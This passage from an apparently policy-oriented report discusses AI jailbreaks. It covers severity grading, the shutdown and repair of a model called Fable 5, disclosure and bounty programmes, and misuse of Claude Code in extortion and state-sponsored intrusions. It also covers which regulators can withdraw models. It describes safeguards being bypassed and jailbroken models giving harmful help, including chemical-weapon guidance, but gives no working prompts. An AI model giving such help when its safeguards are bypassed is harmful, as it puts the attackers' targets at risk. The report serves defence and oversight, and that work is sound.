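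Resilient Cyber calls the four criteria "a solid foundation" but criticises them for leaving out the setting in which the model runs. The same jailbreak does much more damage to a model that controls a company's servers than to a customer service chatbot. CVSS also leaves out the setting, and it doesn't record whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA eventually stopped basing federal repair deadlines on it. The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies being rated, and would prefer to merge the work with a scheme from the security group OWASP. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that scheme.

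In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a broader version, a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (reported in Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). This helps with consistency between companies. But the forum is an industry body, so the objection that developers would be judging their own work still applies.

### Why GPT-5.6 went ahead

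In July, a few days after Fable 5 came back, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, although AISI had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing and expected to find more. Based on the breadth of the bypasses alone, one would have expected GPT-5.6 to be held back and Fable 5 to stay available.

Differences between the underlying models may be part of the explanation. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, whereas OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 below its top cybersecurity rating. A complete failure of Fable's safeguards would therefore have released more dangerous abilities than a complete failure of GPT-5.6's. This is a good reason to hold Fable to a higher standard, but it doesn't explain a shutdown over a technique that unlocked no special abilities.

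AISI's work on Fable 5 makes severity an even less convincing explanation. CNAS, citing Anthropic's release documentation, reports that AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. That result is more worrying than the Amazon finding on CNAS's own depth axis. Anthropic still released the model, and the order followed the Amazon report.

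How the findings reached officials seems to matter more. AISI found the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks before launch while working with OpenAI, which could then fix them. The government was already involved in that release, approving the preview's customers. The Amazon finding came to light after Fable 5 was on sale to the public, and the company and the government disagreed from the start about what it showed. This is an inference, because officials have not publicly explained why they treated the models differently.

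Later tests do not suggest that Fable was the weaker product. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that both models withstood the attacks that broke two rivals, although FAR.AI ran some or all of those tests after Anthropic added its new classifier.

If a developer only has to fix a bypass found before launch but may have to withdraw the model over one found afterwards, it has a strong reason to test thoroughly and invite outside testers early. It also has a reason to discourage reports once the model is on sale, which is dangerous because many bypasses are discovered only when large numbers of people use a model.

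A better rule would justify taking a model offline if the bypass gives attackers serious help that they can't get elsewhere, and if they could use that help before a repair or a temporary wider block is in place. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks left the model's hacking skills intact, so they might have met this test if someone had found them after release and OpenAI had been slow to respond. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding didn't meet the first condition.

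### What a repair fixes

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company adds that in very rare cases the model may still give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Someone who kept retrying might still get through, but at a 1% success rate they would trigger about 99 blocks per success, which should attract attention.

The bigger limitation is that the figure covers one technique, so it doesn't show whether a variation of it would succeed. CAISI may have checked this when it tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic gives no figures from those tests.

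The repair took a little over two weeks, which is within the month that Clymer and colleagues allow their hypothetical developer. But Fable 5 was offline for nearly all of that time. If a truly dangerous technique had leaked while the model stayed available, attackers could have used it for two weeks. A developer can shorten this period of exposure by blocking a much wider range of requests while it trains a more precise safeguard. Anthropic's new classifier partly takes this approach, since it flags harmless coding work more often.

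For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. These promises are useful, but Anthropic confirms the severity itself and has set no time limit for doing so. A report could therefore wait days before the commitment to act immediately applied.

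### Getting the report to the developer

A developer can't repair a jailbreak until it learns about it, and this can take much longer than the repair. The total time for which attackers can use a jailbreak is

exposure = time until someone reports it + time to confirm it + time to repair it

In a hypothetical case, attackers use a secret jailbreak for 60 days before anyone reports it. The developer then takes two days to confirm the report and 14 to fix the system, so the exposure lasts 76 days. Halving the time to fix the system would shorten the exposure by 9%, while halving the time before the report would shorten it by 39%.

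Reporting a jailbreak is harder than it should be. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed the Grok team about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

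Google has argued that reporting programmes are unsuitable because fixing bypasses takes long-term work across several fields. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products, which give researchers no space to explain the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Their reply is persuasive for many attacks. Even a developer that needs months for a full fix would benefit from knowing about the problem sooner.

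Existing bounties restrict what participants can disclose. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts applications all year but requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The rules that Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote forbid participants from disclosing even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed, unless it consents. OpenAI's biology bounty has similar restrictions. If a jailbreak works on three companies' models, a participant who reports it to one may not be allowed to warn the other two.

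It is sensible for a developer to keep a biological jailbreak secret while it still works, because publishing it could help someone cause a catastrophe. Once the developer has fixed the system, that reason no longer applies, at least to a general description that leaves out the prompts and the harmful answers. Permanent silence mainly protects the company's reputation, and it deprives outsiders of evidence about how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take.

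Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, publish it once they agree on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers. However, the channel doesn't pay for findings, and a criminal buyer might. Because biological jailbreaks are at least as serious, Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between the two programmes to outside pressure after the shutdown.

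Gleave and others want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, warn every affected developer at once, and allow publication after a fixed period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre in the United States, has done this for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released a tool, FLARE-AI, that sends reports about AI systems into the same process. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but also works in the field he wants to expand.

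The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that its members have shared vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks with each other. This can help one developer block an attack that first appeared on a competitor's model, but it doesn't help an outside researcher who can't get a response from that model's developer.

### Misuse that reached real victims

Attackers don't report the jailbreaks they use, so developers have to detect the misuse themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding tool, Claude Code, in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. In November, it disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them.

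Anthropic noticed the second campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating it, banning accounts and warning victims. Those ten days of response don't include the time the group had been active before Anthropic noticed, which is the figure that matters most for a standard based on detection. In the extortion case, the number of victims gives a rough idea of the harm done during the delay, since one offender reached 17 organisations before losing access.

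Neither case is a fair test of today's safeguards. Anthropic's first ASL-3 classifiers covered biological weapons, so these attackers faced much weaker barriers to cyber misuse than a user of Fable 5 does. But the cases show that criminals and states will put sustained work into misusing a commercial model, which the arguments for cost and delay depend on. They also show that monitoring can uncover a skilled group, though only after it has reached some of its targets.

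Evidence from 2026 is less precise. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attack planning, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They don't say how much the models contributed or when any developer noticed. These reports weaken the claim that only researchers and hobbyists break safeguards, but they don't show how often safeguards fail.

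When someone reports a new jailbreak, the developer can also search stored conversations to find out whether attackers had already used it. Anthropic keeps conversations for 30 days by default, so it could miss uses older than that. If it stores none of a customer's data, it can't search that customer's conversations at all.

Anthropic has started to address that last gap. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that the company's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud. It could, for example, help reveal an intruder using a bank's stolen credentials. Such systems would be much easier to judge if developers published the time between the first harmful request and the first alert for each confirmed case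 of misuse.

### Who can take a model off the market

Developers can always withdraw their own models, but they lose revenue when they do, and their rules often don't make clear who decides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". Several outside bodies now have some influence over the decision, but their powers differ greatly.

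| Body | What it can do | Can it remove a model? |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Use export controls to bar foreign nationals | Yes, in effect |
| CAISI | Test models and safeguards that developers share | No |
| European Commission | Evaluate models, demand changes, impose fines | Yes, within the EU |
| California | Receive incident reports, seek fines | No |
| Assessors working inside companies | Examine internal evidence, publish findings | No |

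The main US policy is an executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security. It set up a clearinghouse through which agencies deal with software vulnerabilities. After the shutdown, Anthropic promised to work with the government beyond its existing testing agreements. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It will also tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test the repairs.

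These commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for governments to prepare for safeguards that fail. Such testing would probably have helped with Fable 5, because officials would already have known the safeguards when they heard about the bypass. A decision would still be needed after a bypass is found, since AISI tested both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 before release and expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

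The European Commission has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have the developer withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has options short of a shutdown, but the Act doesn't define how severe a jailbreak must be to justify each one.

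US state laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law defines these incidents largely by harm or loss of control, so a jailbreak that has hurt nobody would generally not count. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither law requires a state to approve a model before release.

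Meeting these legal duties doesn't prove that safeguards are sufficient. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template safety framework based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on SB 53. METR said it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could therefore meet these duties and still not know whether to withdraw a model.

Independent assessors have recently gained more access to AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which can publish their findings subject to redactions and requests for delay. Assessors with this access could use the same records as the company's own staff to check whether a jailbreak is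 as minor as the company claims. But they can't order the company to withdraw a model, and if it asks them to delay publication, their findings could come too late to be useful in a dispute that lasts three days.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency make the first assessment. They would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variations, and try it on other companies' models before recommending a response. That response could range from a simple repair to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences while the developer worked on a fix. Under this process, the officials who heard about Amazon's finding in June would have had to find out what Haiku 4.5 could do before deciding whether to shut down Fable 5.
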